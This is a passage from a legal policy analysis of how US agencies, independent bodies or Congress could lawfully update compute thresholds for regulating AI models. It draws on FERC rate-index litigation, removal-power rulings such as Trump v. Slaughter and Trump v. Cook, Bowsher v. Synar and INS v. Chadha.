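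In January 2022 FERC reversed both choices, keeping only the middle 50% of pipelines and using the unadjusted cost figures. This lowered the adjustment to -0.21%, so the $100 ceiling in the example could now rise only to $102.79. Over five years, the gap between the two indexes would grow to about 5%. FERC ordered pipelines to cut their rates to the new ceilings from March 1, 2022, but refused the shippers' request to apply the lower index back to July 2021.

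The pipelines sued, and on July 26, 2024, the D.C. Circuit set aside the 2022 order. In *Liquid Energy Pipeline Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2024) relied on the principle that an agency must amend a rule by the same procedure it used to make it. FERC had taken comments on the original index but not on the lower one.

FERC mainly argued that it had already taken comments in 2020 and that the proceeding had stayed open during the rehearing. Srinivasan replied that this theory would let an agency rewrite a rate method dozens of times, years after it took effect, without consulting the public again. FERC also cited cases in which courts had treated a rule as unfinished while a party was asking the agency to reconsider it. Srinivasan answered that those cases concerned when a party may sue, not when an agency must take comments.

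The court did not decide exactly when an agency loses the freedom to revise a rule on rehearing. It held that the freedom had ended by July 1, 2021, because from that date pipelines had to obey the index or face possible enforcement. Outside rehearings, the cutoff may come earlier. In *Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* (2022), the same court held that an agency had to take comments before withdrawing a rule that was on public display but not yet published in the *Federal Register*.

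The judges rejected the lower index on procedural grounds after it had been used to set rates for more than two years. They did not decide whether it was better.

FERC restored the +0.78% index on September 17, 2024, and a month later proposed to adopt the lower figure again, this time after taking public comments. It dropped the proposal in November 2025. By then the five-year period had less than a year left, pipelines had made their last annual filings under it, and FERC did not want to change the index for a fourth time. The shippers also asked FERC to simply reinstate the lower index, but Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Stabilizes Oil Pipeline Price Index Levels for 2021-2026 Period* (2025) notes that the commission thought this would contradict the court's order.

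FERC then allowed pipelines to invoice shippers for the revenue they had lost between March 2022 and September 2024, according to White & Case's *FERC finalizes five-year review of oil pipeline rate index*, and shippers asked the D.C. Circuit to review the orders. An agency that unlawfully raised a compute threshold could not repair the damage through later billing, because developers would already have released models without the tests or reports the law required.

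FERC's next review also shows how far a final rule may depart from a proposal. In November 2025 the commission proposed an adjustment of -1.42% for July 2026 to June 2031, and in April 2026 it adopted -0.55%. Most of the difference came from the pipelines' argument that their 2019 and 2024 costs were not comparable, because FERC had changed how it calculated investors' returns in between. FERC had proposed not to correct for this but had asked for comments on whether and how it should. Courts accept a final rule that differs from the proposal if the public could have anticipated the change, which is easy to show when the agency explicitly asked about it. An agency proposing a threshold of 3 × 10^25 should therefore also ask for comments on other rates, benchmarks and ways of removing outliers.

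FERC's index method is more than thirty years old and still causes disputes. Commenters in the latest review asked for adjustments ranging from -1.85% to +0.83%. A dissent published by FERC called the correction for investors' returns conceptually flawed and described the removal of outliers as a question that recurs in every cycle. Commissioner David LaCerte defended the majority's approach by saying that "inexactness is an inherent feature of the index, not a flaw" (reported in Holland & Knight, 2026). An efficiency index would also be inherently inexact, and its errors are much larger.

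### Which changes need new comments

Applied to a compute threshold, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests the following answers. No court has ruled on these situations for a compute threshold.

| Change | New round of comments? |
|---|---|
| The agency applies the fixed formula to this year's index | No, if the statute or the first rule provides for it |
| It replaces a benchmark that models have mastered with the next one on a list in the rule | Probably not |
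| It adds a benchmark or data source that the rule did not foresee | Yes |
| It changes how it removes outliers or averages several years | Yes |
| It lowers a threshold already in force after a company or advocacy group asks it to reconsider | Yes |

Errors are harder to classify. FERC admitted that it had inadvertently used outdated 2014 data for the +0.78% index. The 2022 order fixed this, but the fix was lost when the court set the order aside. FERC proposed it again in 2024 and then withdrew the proposal, so the index kept the old data until it expired in June 2026. A threshold rule should include a procedure for errors, such as a fixed period in which anyone can report a wrong compute figure and a duty to publish the corrected result. The agency would then be applying its rule when it made a correction.

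FERC's index is cumulative, because each year's ceiling is a multiple of the last one. To remove an old mistake from future rates, FERC would have had to make pipelines recalculate four years of ceilings, which it called an unprecedented departure from its policies. Some also objected that the recalculation would be retroactive. A compute threshold would avoid this problem if it were calculated each year from the original 10^26, as the merger thresholds are calculated from their base year.

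### Good cause and statutory deadlines

An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish the finding with its reasons. Courts interpret the exception narrowly.

"Unnecessary" looks like the best fit for an update that only applies a formula, but courts have mostly reserved the word for minor changes that matter little to the public. In *Utility Solid Waste Activities Group v. EPA* (2001), the Environmental Protection Agency had amended a rule on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, without taking comments because it considered the change a correction. The D.C. Circuit set the amendment aside. Lowering a threshold by two thirds and bringing new companies under the law is not minor either. The agency's better argument would be that the public has already commented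 on the formula and that the official has no discretion left for comments to influence.

An agency could claim urgency if a new training method suddenly made dangerous models cheap to train, but ordinary efficiency gains are too predictable to qualify. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected an emergency rule that let an engine manufacturer pay penalties instead of meeting an emissions standard. The EPA had adopted the standard eleven years earlier and had had plenty of time to act.

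Agencies that claim good cause often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. A court may strike down the interim threshold if it later finds that the agency lacked good cause. But in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules issued after comments on interim ones. An agency that issues an interim threshold should therefore answer the comments fully and finalize the rule quickly.

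Courts have usually held that a statutory deadline does not by itself excuse an agency from taking comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a later statute changes the Act's requirements only if it does so expressly. In *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998), Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to publish a fee schedule "as an interim final rule" and seek comments afterwards, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this as enough to let the agency skip comments before issuing the rule. A deadline is more useful against delay, because people harmed when an agency misses it can ask a court to order the agency to act. The agency usually keeps its power to act after the deadline.

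### Civil penalties and export controls

Congress has already exempted one kind of formula update from public comment. A 2015 law requires agencies to adjust their maximum civil penalties by January 15 of each year, "notwithstanding section 553", the section that requires notice and comment. Agencies multiply each penalty by the change in consumer prices between one October and the next, and officials have no discretion over the result. The multiplier for 2025 was 1.02598, so a maximum penalty of $100,000 rose to $102,598.

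However, the formula depends on a single statistic. The government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025, so the figure needed for the next adjustment did not exist. A compute formula would be more vulnerable to missing data, because its index would depend on benchmarks that go out of use and on compute estimates that developers may stop publishing.

Congress could combine the penalty law's exemption with a full rulemaking for the method by adding two subsections to the sample clause and replacing "by rule" with "by notice" in subsection (b):

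> (e) The Director shall adopt the method for the index by rule under section 553 of title 5, United States Code, and may change the method only by the same procedure. The rule shall provide for correcting errors in the data.
>
> (f) By January 31 of each year the Secretary shall publish the new threshold amount in the Federal Register, notwithstanding section 553 of title 5, United States Code. If the Director has not published a new index, the previous amount applies.

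Subsection (e) opens the disputed choices to comment from developers, and subsection (f) removes the comment procedure where comments could change nothing. Under the fallback, however, an agency that wanted to keep the threshold high could do so by not publishing the index. Congress should therefore also set a court-enforceable deadline for publishing it.

Export controls have a much broader exemption. 50 U.S.C. 4821, part of a 2018 statute, exempts actions under the export control law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on comments and judicial review. BIS can therefore act within days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a rule on remote access to advanced chips that BIS filed on November 16, 2026, and that took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) wrote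 that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

One such rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. It contained a compute threshold for models, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes as adjustable. GAO, the congressional audit office, lists January 13 as the rule's effective date and May 15 as its main compliance date. By then the new administration had abandoned it. In May, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal repeal. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the repeal came about a year and a half later.

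The exemption would make updates to a compute threshold fast and hard to challenge in court, but it would also let the next administration change or abandon the threshold just as quickly, without having to answer anyone who relied on it. An agency bound by the Administrative Procedure Act has to explain a repeal and take comments on it. This protects developers from a careless agency and makes it harder for a later administration that opposes the threshold to remove it.

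BIS could not use the exemption for a general domestic threshold, because the export control law covers exports and related transfers of technology. A company that trains a model in Virginia and sells access to it in Ohio is not exporting anything. The 2024 reporting proposal relied instead on the Defense Production Act, which separately requires at least 30 days for comments.

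## Assigning updates to an independent body modelled on the Federal Reserve

The President can usually dismiss the official in charge of updating a compute threshold, whether the agency uses ordinary rulemaking or the export-control exemption. An administration that dislikes the threshold can therefore replace whoever calculates it. For ninety years Congress could partly prevent this through removal protection, which gave the heads of some agencies fixed terms and let the President dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

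On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal by the President. On the same day, it left that protection in place for the Federal Reserve. A new body that sets a binding compute threshold would almost certainly fall under the general rule. Congress can still have an expert body calculate the efficiency index, as long as an officer whom the President can dismiss decides whether to adopt the result.

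### The case for the Federal Reserve model

The President appoints the seven governors of the Federal Reserve's Board, with the Senate's consent, to staggered fourteen-year terms, so one seat comes open every two years. If all seven served their full terms, a President could choose only two of them in four years. The Board sets its own budget, funds it mainly from the central bank's earnings, and employs several hundred economists. Governors may not own bank shares, and those who leave early may not work for a member bank for two years.

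The usual argument for an independent central bank is that politicians gain from cheap credit before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton argued that even a suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit.

Compute thresholds create a similar conflict of interest. A high threshold pleases developers immediately, while the harm from a dangerous model that nobody examined may come years later, under another President. An administration could also lower the threshold to burden the rivals of a company it favours. Whoever produces the index has to make judgments with large effects, such as whether to exclude a doubtful model family.

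The analogy is also weaker because the Federal Reserve reconsiders interest rates about eight times a year and could not work from a fixed formula, but Congress can write most of the formula for a compute threshold itself. Fewer decisions would therefore need the protection of an independent body. In addition, the commercial banks that the Federal Reserve regulates own its twelve regional banks, whose presidents vote on interest rates. If some AI developers had a similar role in setting the threshold, others could object that private companies were exercising governmental power.

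Funding the body through fees on covered developers would give it a financial reason to lower the threshold, because more developers would then pay. Congress could avoid this by fixing the total amount and dividing it among the developers. The Supreme Court upheld a comparable form of independent funding in 2024, when it allowed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its budget from the Federal Reserve's earnings.

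### Trump v. Slaughter

Removal protection rested on a New Deal case. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the restriction. It reasoned that the FTC was not purely executive, because it acted partly as an aid to the legislature, for example by reporting to Congress, and partly like a court.

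In 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of the reasons for removal listed in the statute. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Bedoya resigned during the lawsuit, and a district court found that Slaughter was entitled to resume her duties. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

The President won by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the President. Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the President must control it (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

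*Trump v. Slaughter* removes the most obvious defence of an independent compute commission. Before 2026, supporters could have argued that setting a compute threshold was quasi-legislative work of the kind *Humphrey's Executor* protected. But Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) indicates that the Court now regards filling in the details of a statutory scheme as executive work.

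The ruling covers principal officers, the senior officials who answer directly to the President, at executive agencies. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the ruling does not directly address civil servants or inferior officers, who work under another appointed official, but gives the President an argument for dismissing them too. In the ABA Journal, Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called the language exceptionally broad and said it could give the President direct control over nearly all federal employees. The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power, according to Mayer Brown, so it is unclear how far the ruling affects an office that only publishes figures.

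### Trump v. Cook

On August 20, 2025, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency posted a letter on social media accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, of having claimed two homes as her principal residence to get cheaper mortgages in 2021. Within half an hour, President Trump called on her to resign, and five days later he announced that he had dismissed her for cause. Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she keep her post for the time being. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

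In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused the government's request by five votes to four. Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that only the President can judge whether there is cause. He also rejected both sides' definitions of cause. The government's included any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook's excluded anything she did in private before taking office. A President needs a substantial reason to remove a governor. Judges will consider how serious the misconduct was, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the President simply wanted someone more agreeable.

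The majority did not need to decide whether a false mortgage statement would be sufficient cause to remove Cook. Congress had given governors a fixed term and allowed removal only for cause, and the Court had held in 1901 that officers with that kind of tenure must receive notice and a chance to respond before they are dismissed. A social media post did not meet this requirement. The President had to give Cook some explanation of the evidence, a way to answer and a deadline.

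The protection is therefore weaker than the result suggests. The President may start again with a proper notice, and a court would then have to decide whether the facts amount to cause. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* quotes a former Treasury official who was unsure how a second attempt would fare. Trump had also threatened to dismiss Jerome Powell if he stayed on as a governor after his term as chairman ended in May, according to WTTW's *Supreme Court Says Fed’s Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026), but Powell stayed.

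Hundreds of federal officers have terms of several years but serve at the President's pleasure. In *Cook*, Roberts also explained that the end date limits their time in office but does not guarantee that they will serve until then. After *Slaughter*, if Congress gave the head of a compute office a ten-year term, the President could still dismiss that person on the first day.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

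Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Justice Clarence Thomas, who was on the winning side in *Slaughter*, thought the same reasoning had to apply to the Federal Reserve. In his view, the Board does executive work when it writes and enforces rules for much of the economy, so the President must be able to dismiss its members.

Thomas also disputed Roberts's account of the Federal Reserve's history. Roberts had traced it back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. According to Thomas, these were corporations that provided banking services to the government and had no sovereign power. They did not officially set monetary policy, and they did not regulate other banks or lend to them in a crisis. He found it odd to describe the Federal Reserve as part of an American tradition, because its founders admired Germany's central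 bank and ridiculed American practice.

The majority answered that the generation that wrote the Constitution also placed the First Bank beyond the President's control, because it had seen what political manipulation of money could do. Roberts conceded that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than the early banks, but thought an institution could grow with the economy as long as it kept to the same principle that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. Kavanaugh added in a concurring opinion that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause economic turmoil.

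Roberts relied on a long historical practice, not on an argument that the Board's work is something other than executive, so the exception does not extend easily to new bodies that resemble the Federal Reserve. No early Congress created an independent office to measure technology. The arguments about expertise, long horizons and elections apply to a compute commission too, but they also applied to the FTC.

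The constitutional question was also less contested than usual. The government did not challenge the removal protection, and Roberts discussed it only to answer Thomas. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in her dissent that the Court should not have addressed it at this stage, and Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected similarly. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the protection's constitutionality as part of the holding, and Kavanaugh pointed out that only Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional.

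Congress could try to use the exception by having the Board of Governors set the compute threshold. Roberts anticipated such a move in a footnote to the majority opinion, writing that upholding the Federal Reserve's present powers does not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". A threshold for AI models has almost nothing to do with monetary policy. The assignment would also expose the Board to a new constitutional challenge, which its defenders have good reason to avoid.

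### Budget calculations in Bowsher v. Synar

The closest precedent for a formula applied by an officer outside the President's control is *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In 1985 Congress set yearly limits on the federal deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if the deficit was projected to exceed them. The President's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts for every programme. They sent their figures to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Comptroller General reviewed them and reported the final cuts, which the President had to order without changes.

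Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for one of several listed reasons. The Supreme Court therefore struck down the arrangement, seven to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that an officer Congress can remove answers to Congress, which may not execute the laws it passes.

Burger rejected the argument by defenders of the 1985 law that the Comptroller General was only doing arithmetic. The Comptroller General had to judge uncertain facts, such as how the economy would develop, and interpret the statute to know which calculations it required. The final figures also bound the President. Burger called interpreting a statute in order to carry it out "the very essence" of executing the law.

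An annual compute threshold fits this description closely. Someone has to decide what counts as the same performance, estimate how much less computation developers need to reach it, and set a number that determines which developers the law covers. If a body outside the President's control set that number and the Secretary of Commerce could only publish it, a developer could argue that the Secretary was in the same position as the President in 1986.

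A fixed yearly cut, or a formula applied to a figure such as gross national product, is harder to classify because the officer has little or nothing to decide. But the holding in *Bowsher* did not depend on how much discretion the Comptroller General had, as long as he had some and the result was binding. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the formula alone to keep an update outside the President's control.

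The 1985 law included a fallback in case a court struck down the Comptroller General's role. A special committee of both houses would turn the two offices' estimates into a joint resolution for Congress to pass and the President to sign. Congress used this fallback within weeks of the ruling to confirm $11.7 billion in cuts that were already in force.

The fallback also influenced the remedy. The Comptroller General had argued that the Court should fix any constitutional problem by striking down Congress's power to remove him, leaving his duties alone. Burger refused, because the fallback showed that Congress was willing to give up those duties instead. A compute statute should be equally clear about what happens if a court finds a body's independence unconstitutional. For example, Congress could provide that the body keeps its duties under presidential control, or that its duties pass to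 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Without such a clause, a court would probably remove the protection and keep the body, as the Supreme Court did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court added that decisions by an unlawfully protected official are not automatically void, and that a challenger has to show that the protection caused harm. A developer who challenged a threshold on this ground would need to show, for instance, that the President would have replaced the official and obtained a different number. This would be hard to prove if the index followed a published method.

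### Whether publishing an index is executive power

A nonbinding index is much safer from constitutional challenge. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court reviewed the Federal Election Commission when Congress had appointed some of its members. The Court held that a commission appointed this way could not enforce the law or write rules, but could investigate and inform, since Congress can give that work to its own committees. The Congressional Budget Office has published budget estimates on this basis for decades.

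*Slaughter* does not seem to have changed this. According to Gibson Dunn, the Court accepted that not every office carries executive power and left open the position of agencies in the legislative branch. The President would therefore be unable to dismiss the officials responsible for an efficiency index published by GAO, but the index could not become law by itself.

The position inside the executive branch is less certain. Arguably, a statistical office that only reports facts has no executive power for the President to control. *Humphrey's Executor* described the FTC's reports to Congress in similar terms, but that precedent is gone, and Metzger's reading of *Slaughter* would apply to the office's head simply because the head is one of the President's subordinates. A figure can also have legal consequences even if its publisher issues no orders. For example, other statutes tie Social Security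 benefits and civil penalties to the consumer price index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes. A court could regard a compute index the same way, and a President would have good reason to ask it to.

The test in both branches is therefore whether someone else still has a real decision to make once the figure is published. In the earlier sample clause, the Director of NIST publishes the index and the Secretary "shall consider no other factor". This is lawful because the President can dismiss both officials. If Congress moved the index to GAO and kept the same wording, the clause would have the same defect as the statute in *Bowsher*.

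### Delegation to bodies the President does not control

An independent body would also have made the delegation easier to challenge. In his concurrence in *Consumers' Research* (2025), Kavanaugh argued that delegating power to an executive agency is less troubling because the President answers to voters for what the agency does, whereas no elected official is responsible for an independent agency's decisions. He thought courts could deal with this by reconsidering removal protection or by applying a stricter delegation test to independent agencies. The Court took the first approach in *Slaughter*.

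On Kavanaugh's view, a grant of power over compute thresholds is safer now that a removable officer must hold it. Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* is less reassuring. Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means* explains his argument that independent agencies held delegated legislative and judicial power as well as executive power, and that the President alone now controls all of it. He asked how Congress and the courts might respond to this concentration of power. One possible response is a stricter intelligible-principle requirement.

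Both views support a narrow delegation. Congress can no longer reassure critics of a broad one by pointing to a bipartisan board, so it has to write the limits into the formula.

### The debit-card fee case

Independence would not have exempted the threshold from judicial review. In 2025, a federal judge in North Dakota struck down a numerical limit set by the Federal Reserve, for reasons unrelated to the rules on removing its governors.

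When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank and passes the cost on to the shop. In 2010 Congress ordered that when the customer's bank has at least $10 billion in assets, this fee must be "reasonable and proportional" to that bank's cost for the transaction. It told the Federal Reserve Board to set the standards. The Board had to consider the additional cost of authorising, clearing and settling a particular payment and ignore costs not specific to that payment.

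The Board first proposed a cap of 12 cents. Its final rule of 2011 allowed 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, or 23 cents on a purchase of $40, and a further cent for banks that took steps against fraud. The Board had read the statute as allowing a third group of costs, including fraud losses, that were specific to a payment but not part of its additional processing cost.

Retailers sued, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Federal Reserve Board's reading because, under Chevron deference, it was a reasonable interpretation of a badly drafted provision. In 2021 Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that had opened in 2018, joined a new suit against the rule. Lower courts dismissed the suit as too late, but in 2024 the Supreme Court held that the time limit had not expired for a business that did not exist when the Board issued the rule. The case went back to the district court.

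On August 6, 2025, Judge Daniel Traynor ruled for Corner Post. Because *Loper Bright* had ended Chevron deference, he interpreted the statute himself and found that it recognizes only two groups of costs, those the Board must consider and those it must ignore. He concluded that the Board had included costs Congress had excluded, and he set the cap aside. He suspended his order during any appeal because large banks' fees would otherwise have had no limit. The Board appealed to the Eighth Circuit.

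Congress expressly granted the authority in this case and used "reasonable", one of the flexible words that *Loper Bright* gives as examples. The cap still failed in court because Congress had also limited which costs count, and a judge decides what those limits mean. A compute statute would raise the same dispute if it told an agency to count "training computation" but ignore computation "not specific to the model", unless it also let the Secretary define both categories.

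Courts have been less willing to review interest rates themselves. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by businesses and individuals who blamed the Federal Reserve's policy for their losses, because they could not trace the losses clearly enough to the conduct they challenged. Challenges to a compute threshold would not face this obstacle, because a developer that has to publish a safety framework when the threshold falls from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 can easily identify the cause.

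### An expert body publishes and a removable officer adopts

In 1987, Congress solved the problem raised in *Bowsher* by giving the final calculation to the President's budget office, whose director the President can dismiss, while CBO continued to publish its own estimates. Under a later version of the law, if the two offices disagreed about the cost of new spending, the budget office had to explain the difference to Congress. The same arrangement would suit updates to a compute threshold.

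| Who produces the index | Who sets the threshold | Likely position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A commission with removal protection | The same commission | A court would remove the protection |
| The Federal Reserve Board | The Board | Doubtful, because the power is unrelated to monetary policy |
| GAO | The Secretary, who must accept the index | Unconstitutional under *Bowsher* |
| GAO | The Secretary, who may depart from the index with reasons | Probably lawful |
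| The Director of NIST | The Secretary, who must accept the index | Lawful, but the President controls both |

These are predictions, since no court has considered any of the designs for compute. In the fourth, the Secretary needs a genuine power to disagree. Congress can still limit the grounds for disagreement to the accuracy of the index, so that the Secretary cannot reject it because the threshold would be unpopular:

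> The Secretary shall review the published index and may use a different efficiency gain only if the Secretary finds from the evidence that the different figure is more accurate. The Secretary shall publish the reasons, any response from the body that produced the index, and the amount that the index would have given.

Air pollution law has a similar rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air quality standards with advice from a committee of scientists, and it must explain any important difference between its proposal and the committee's recommendations. Courts have enforced this duty without treating the recommendations as binding. The committee recommended a fine-particle limit of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre, but the EPA set it at 15. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back because the agency had not adequately explained how that level protected public health.

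In 2013 the same court upheld an ozone limit looser than the committee wanted. The committee had not made clear whether its recommendation was a scientific finding or a policy preference, and the agency was entitled to make the policy choice itself. A body that publishes an efficiency index should therefore report only its measurements and offer no opinion on what the threshold should be, so that a Secretary who departs from the index has to dispute a measurement.

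The statute can also make rejecting the index slower than accepting it. Under the sample clause in the section on rulemaking, the Secretary publishes each new threshold without public comments. Congress could limit this exemption to years in which the Secretary accepts the index unchanged and require a full round of comments for any other figure. An administration that wanted to keep a threshold of 10^26 would have to propose it, publish its evidence and answer objections. But it could also simply miss the deadline, so the law needs a consequence for delay. If NIST produces the index, Congress can provide that it applies automatically after 30 days. If GAO produces it, an automatic effect would bring back the problem in *Bowsher*, and the better remedy is a deadline that a court can enforce.

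The Secretary's power to depart from the index lets developers argue every year that the Secretary should have used another figure. Congress could reduce these disputes by stating that a Secretary who accepts the index need only confirm that the body followed its published method.

### Presidential pressure on statistical officials

Separating publication from adoption protects the threshold only if the publisher can report unwelcome figures. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the numbers had been manipulated. She had a four-year term but no protection from removal.

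The dismissal did not visibly change the figures. Her deputy, a career official, took over temporarily, and the next report, on September 5, was also weak, with 22,000 new jobs and a June figure revised to a loss. The Bureau collects its data by a documented method, and many people would have to cooperate to falsify the data. This is some evidence that a fixed method and a professional staff can withstand the dismissal of an agency's head.

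An AI efficiency index would be easier to influence than employment statistics. Employment estimates draw on surveys of over a hundred thousand employers, while an efficiency index may depend on a few dozen models and on judgments about which of them to trust. A new director could change the result severalfold by excluding one outlier, without falsifying anything. Protection therefore has to come mainly from requirements on the method. If the body must publish its data and code, outside researchers can recalculate the index and show how much a single exclusion changed it. Requiring rulemaking for any change to the method would also prevent a new director from changing it quietly.

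Officials below the head of an agency may still have some legal protection from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court still recognised an exception to the President's removal power for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. Congress could have the Secretary appoint a chief statistician for the index and allow dismissal only for cause. The President could dismiss the Secretary but would need a new Secretary to find cause to dismiss the statistician. *Slaughter* did not directly decide whether this exception survives, and the government would probably argue that it does not.

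Congress could also require the President to explain a dismissal in advance. Under federal law, a President must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without notice. A federal judge later found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

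Advisers are no safer from dismissal. The Biden administration dismissed all the members of EPA's air pollution committee in 2021 and appointed new ones, whom the Trump administration dismissed in January 2025. Each administration could then choose its own advisers. A compute index that relied on one advisory committee would have the same weakness.

GAO is the publisher best protected from the White House. The Comptroller General, who heads it, serves a single fifteen-year term and cannot be dismissed by the President without Congress. GAO already audits federal programmes and reviews technology, though it would have to hire specialists in AI measurement. It also answers to Congress, which developers also lobby, and the threshold would still depend on a Secretary whom the President can replace.

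Congress could combine the two by having NIST produce the index that the Secretary adopts and having GAO recalculate it independently every year. GAO's figure would have no legal force, so it would raise no problem under *Bowsher*. If the two figures differed widely, Congress would learn this from an official the President could not fire for reporting it, and a developer or advocacy group could cite the difference in court.

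## Requiring the legislature to approve each update

If the legislature enacts every new compute threshold, no agency has to show that it had the power to choose the number, took comments on it or gave good reasons for it. But each update needs a new law, and legislatures often leave old numbers unchanged. California, New York and Illinois chose this route for their 10^26 thresholds, and a bill in the US Senate would do the same for federal law. Neither the state laws nor the Senate bill guarantees that legislators will ever vote on an update.

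### Why an enacted number is hard to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies, and its definition of an agency excludes Congress. Congress can therefore change a threshold without publishing data, inviting comments or giving reasons. The nondelegation doctrine does not prevent this either, because Congress makes the decision itself.

Judges are also much more lenient about the number when Congress sets it. A developer could argue that the law has no good reason to treat a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations differently from one trained with 0.9 × 10^26. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute about which cable systems need a local franchise, the Supreme Court held that courts must uphold an economic distinction of this kind if any conceivable facts could justify it. Congress may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data",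 but an agency that defended its threshold with speculation would probably lose.

The remaining legal challenges mostly concern the duties the law imposes. Developers can argue that requiring them to publish safety frameworks compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, or that a new threshold unfairly covers models they trained before it took effect. They can ask a court to decide which computation counts toward the threshold, and since *Loper Bright* the court would not defer to an agency's interpretation. Courts can also strike down a state threshold if federal law overrides it or if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

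Numbers set by statute tend to stay unchanged. Congress kept the merger-notification threshold at $15 million from 1976 to 2000, while consumer prices roughly tripled, and then adopted a formula that adjusts it yearly. The federal minimum wage has no such formula and has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009.

### Chadha and the one-chamber veto

Congress once had a quicker way to supervise agencies. From the 1930s on, it wrote clauses into statutes that let one chamber, both chambers or a single committee cancel an agency's decision without involving the President. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

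Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya, came to Ohio as a student and overstayed his visa. In 1974 an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would have caused him extreme hardship. The statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which is a legislative act. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass such an act and present it to the President, who may veto it. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed a decision that applied the same rule to a case in which both chambers had vetoed a Federal Trade Commission rule on used cars.

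The same reasoning applies to approvals as well as vetoes. If a statute brought the Secretary's new threshold into force as soon as the House approved it, the House alone would be changing developers' legal duties. Congress therefore has to approve the threshold by joint resolution, which passes both chambers and goes to the President like a bill. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the President, so it cannot change the threshold.

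A statute that includes an invalid legislative veto may leave the agency with more power than Congress intended. In *Chadha* the Court struck down the veto clause but kept the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) it removed a veto over labour regulations and kept the rest of the programme, after asking whether Congress would have enacted the programme without the veto. If a compute statute let the Secretary lower the threshold unless either chamber objected, a court might well remove the veto and leave the Secretary free to act alone. Congress can prevent this by stating that the Secretary's power lapses if a court strikes down the veto.

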